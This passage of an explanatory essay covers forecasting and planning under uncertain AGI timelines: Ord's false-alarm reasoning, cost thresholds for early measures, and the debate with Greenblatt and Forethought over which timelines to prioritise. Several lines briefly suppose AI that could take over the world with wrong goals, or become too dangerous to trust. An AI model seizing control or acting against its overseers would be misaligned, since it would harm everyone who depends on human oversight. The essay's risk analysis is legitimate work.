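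People who warn repeatedly can also lose credibility. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because many people took *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. In a discussion of his argument, one commenter asked why *AI 2027* hadn't used a later year, since its writers' medians were later. One of the writers replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started and that changing a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. Someone else defended warning people about a serious risk even if it probably won't happen that soon.

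A warning can be right even if nothing happens. Ord compares governments to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor should prepare, even though the volcano won't erupt after four out of five such warnings. Yudkowsky can't remember a fire alarm in his life that was for a real fire, but people still leave the building because leaving takes only a few minutes.

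The acceptable number of false alarms therefore depends on the cost of responding. If a measure costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of damage if AGI came early, it is worth taking when the chance of early AGI is above 2%. If it costs $40 million, the chance has to be above 80%. Past failed predictions are a much better argument against expensive, hard-to-reverse measures than against cheap ones.

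A government could start the cheap measures now and tie the expensive ones to tests it defines in advance. In the invented example above, it would hold back a measure that requires at least a 50% chance of AGI while the forecast was 47.5%, then go ahead if AI passed the test and the forecast rose to 58%. This would partly answer Yudkowsky's complaint that people who want to act later have no schedule for what they will do and when. People might still argue about whether AI had passed the test, but they couldn't change the test afterwards.

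### Planning when the date could be next year or next century

Some preparation takes so long that people have to start before they know whether they have enough time. In March 2026, Ord argued that most people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of picking an early or a late one. His median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He used the term to mean, roughly, AI that was doubling the pace of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals.

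He says the range is so wide because informed people disagree widely and each of them is also very uncertain. At the time, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

Disagreement among experts is a good reason to be less certain, but not a reason to weight them all equally. Forecasters who expected fast progress have been more accurate recently, so it is reasonable to give their forecasts somewhat more weight. Even so, their ranges are wide enough that planning around a single year would be unwise.

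Ord uses the example of writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have much effect. He gives about a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive before then, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Even if the chance were 50%, a book that would do three times as much good as the best quick project would still be better. In 2009, Ord helped start Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Most of that growth came after the first three years, so someone planning only three years ahead would not have counted it.

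Ryan Greenblatt replied that he largely agreed about the uncertainty but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He also thought people's work does more good if AI arrives soon, because fewer people are preparing for that case, the danger is greater, and it's easier to plan for a world that resembles today's.

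The value of the work can matter as much as the date. The table below uses Ord's probabilities, but the values in the third column are invented.

| When transformative AI arrives | Ord's probability | Relative value of preparing | Share of total expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within five years | 20% | 3 | 56% |
| Later, but by 2038 | 30% | 1 | 28% |
| After 2038 | 50% | 1/3 | 16% |

With these values, someone who accepts Ord's forecast would have reason to follow Greenblatt's advice. If preparing were equally valuable in every period, half of the expected value would come from the years after 2038. So Ord and Greenblatt could agree on the forecast and still disagree about what people should work on.

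Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that the timeline in which work is most valuable depends on who is doing it. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Researchers who already know how to reduce the risk of an AI takeover probably do the most good in the 2027 scenario. Funders may do more good in the 2035 scenario, since it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year. For other dangers, such as a few people using AI to seize power, Forethought thinks work is most valuable if AGI is more than ten years away.

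Forethought describes this as a rough note, and its comparison depends on political judgements, including how much worse the future would be if China had more influence over it. But its point about timing doesn't rely on them. It takes many years to build an AI safety community in China or for a junior politician to reach high office, so people can't put off such work until it looks certain that advanced AI will arrive late.

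Greenblatt expects preparations for early AGI to remain fairly useful if it comes late. This is true of many preparations, including most research on controlling AI systems. One person objected that AI companies use similar reasoning to justify building more powerful models. They say AGI could come soon, so careful people should be at the forefront, and then their work speeds up progress. If AGI would otherwise have been decades away, that strategy could do serious harm by using up time that everyone else needed.

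Long research projects may be useful even if AGI comes early. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that researchers could hand unfinished work to AI systems. This fits the evidence that models are better at engineering than at deciding what is worth doing, since people would already have chosen the direction. Handing work over would help only if AI became able to continue the safety research before it became too dangerous to trust with that research.

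Ord doesn't think each person has to prepare for every date. He thinks people who can do something useful this year should do it, while someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it, even though AGI might arrive before they finish.
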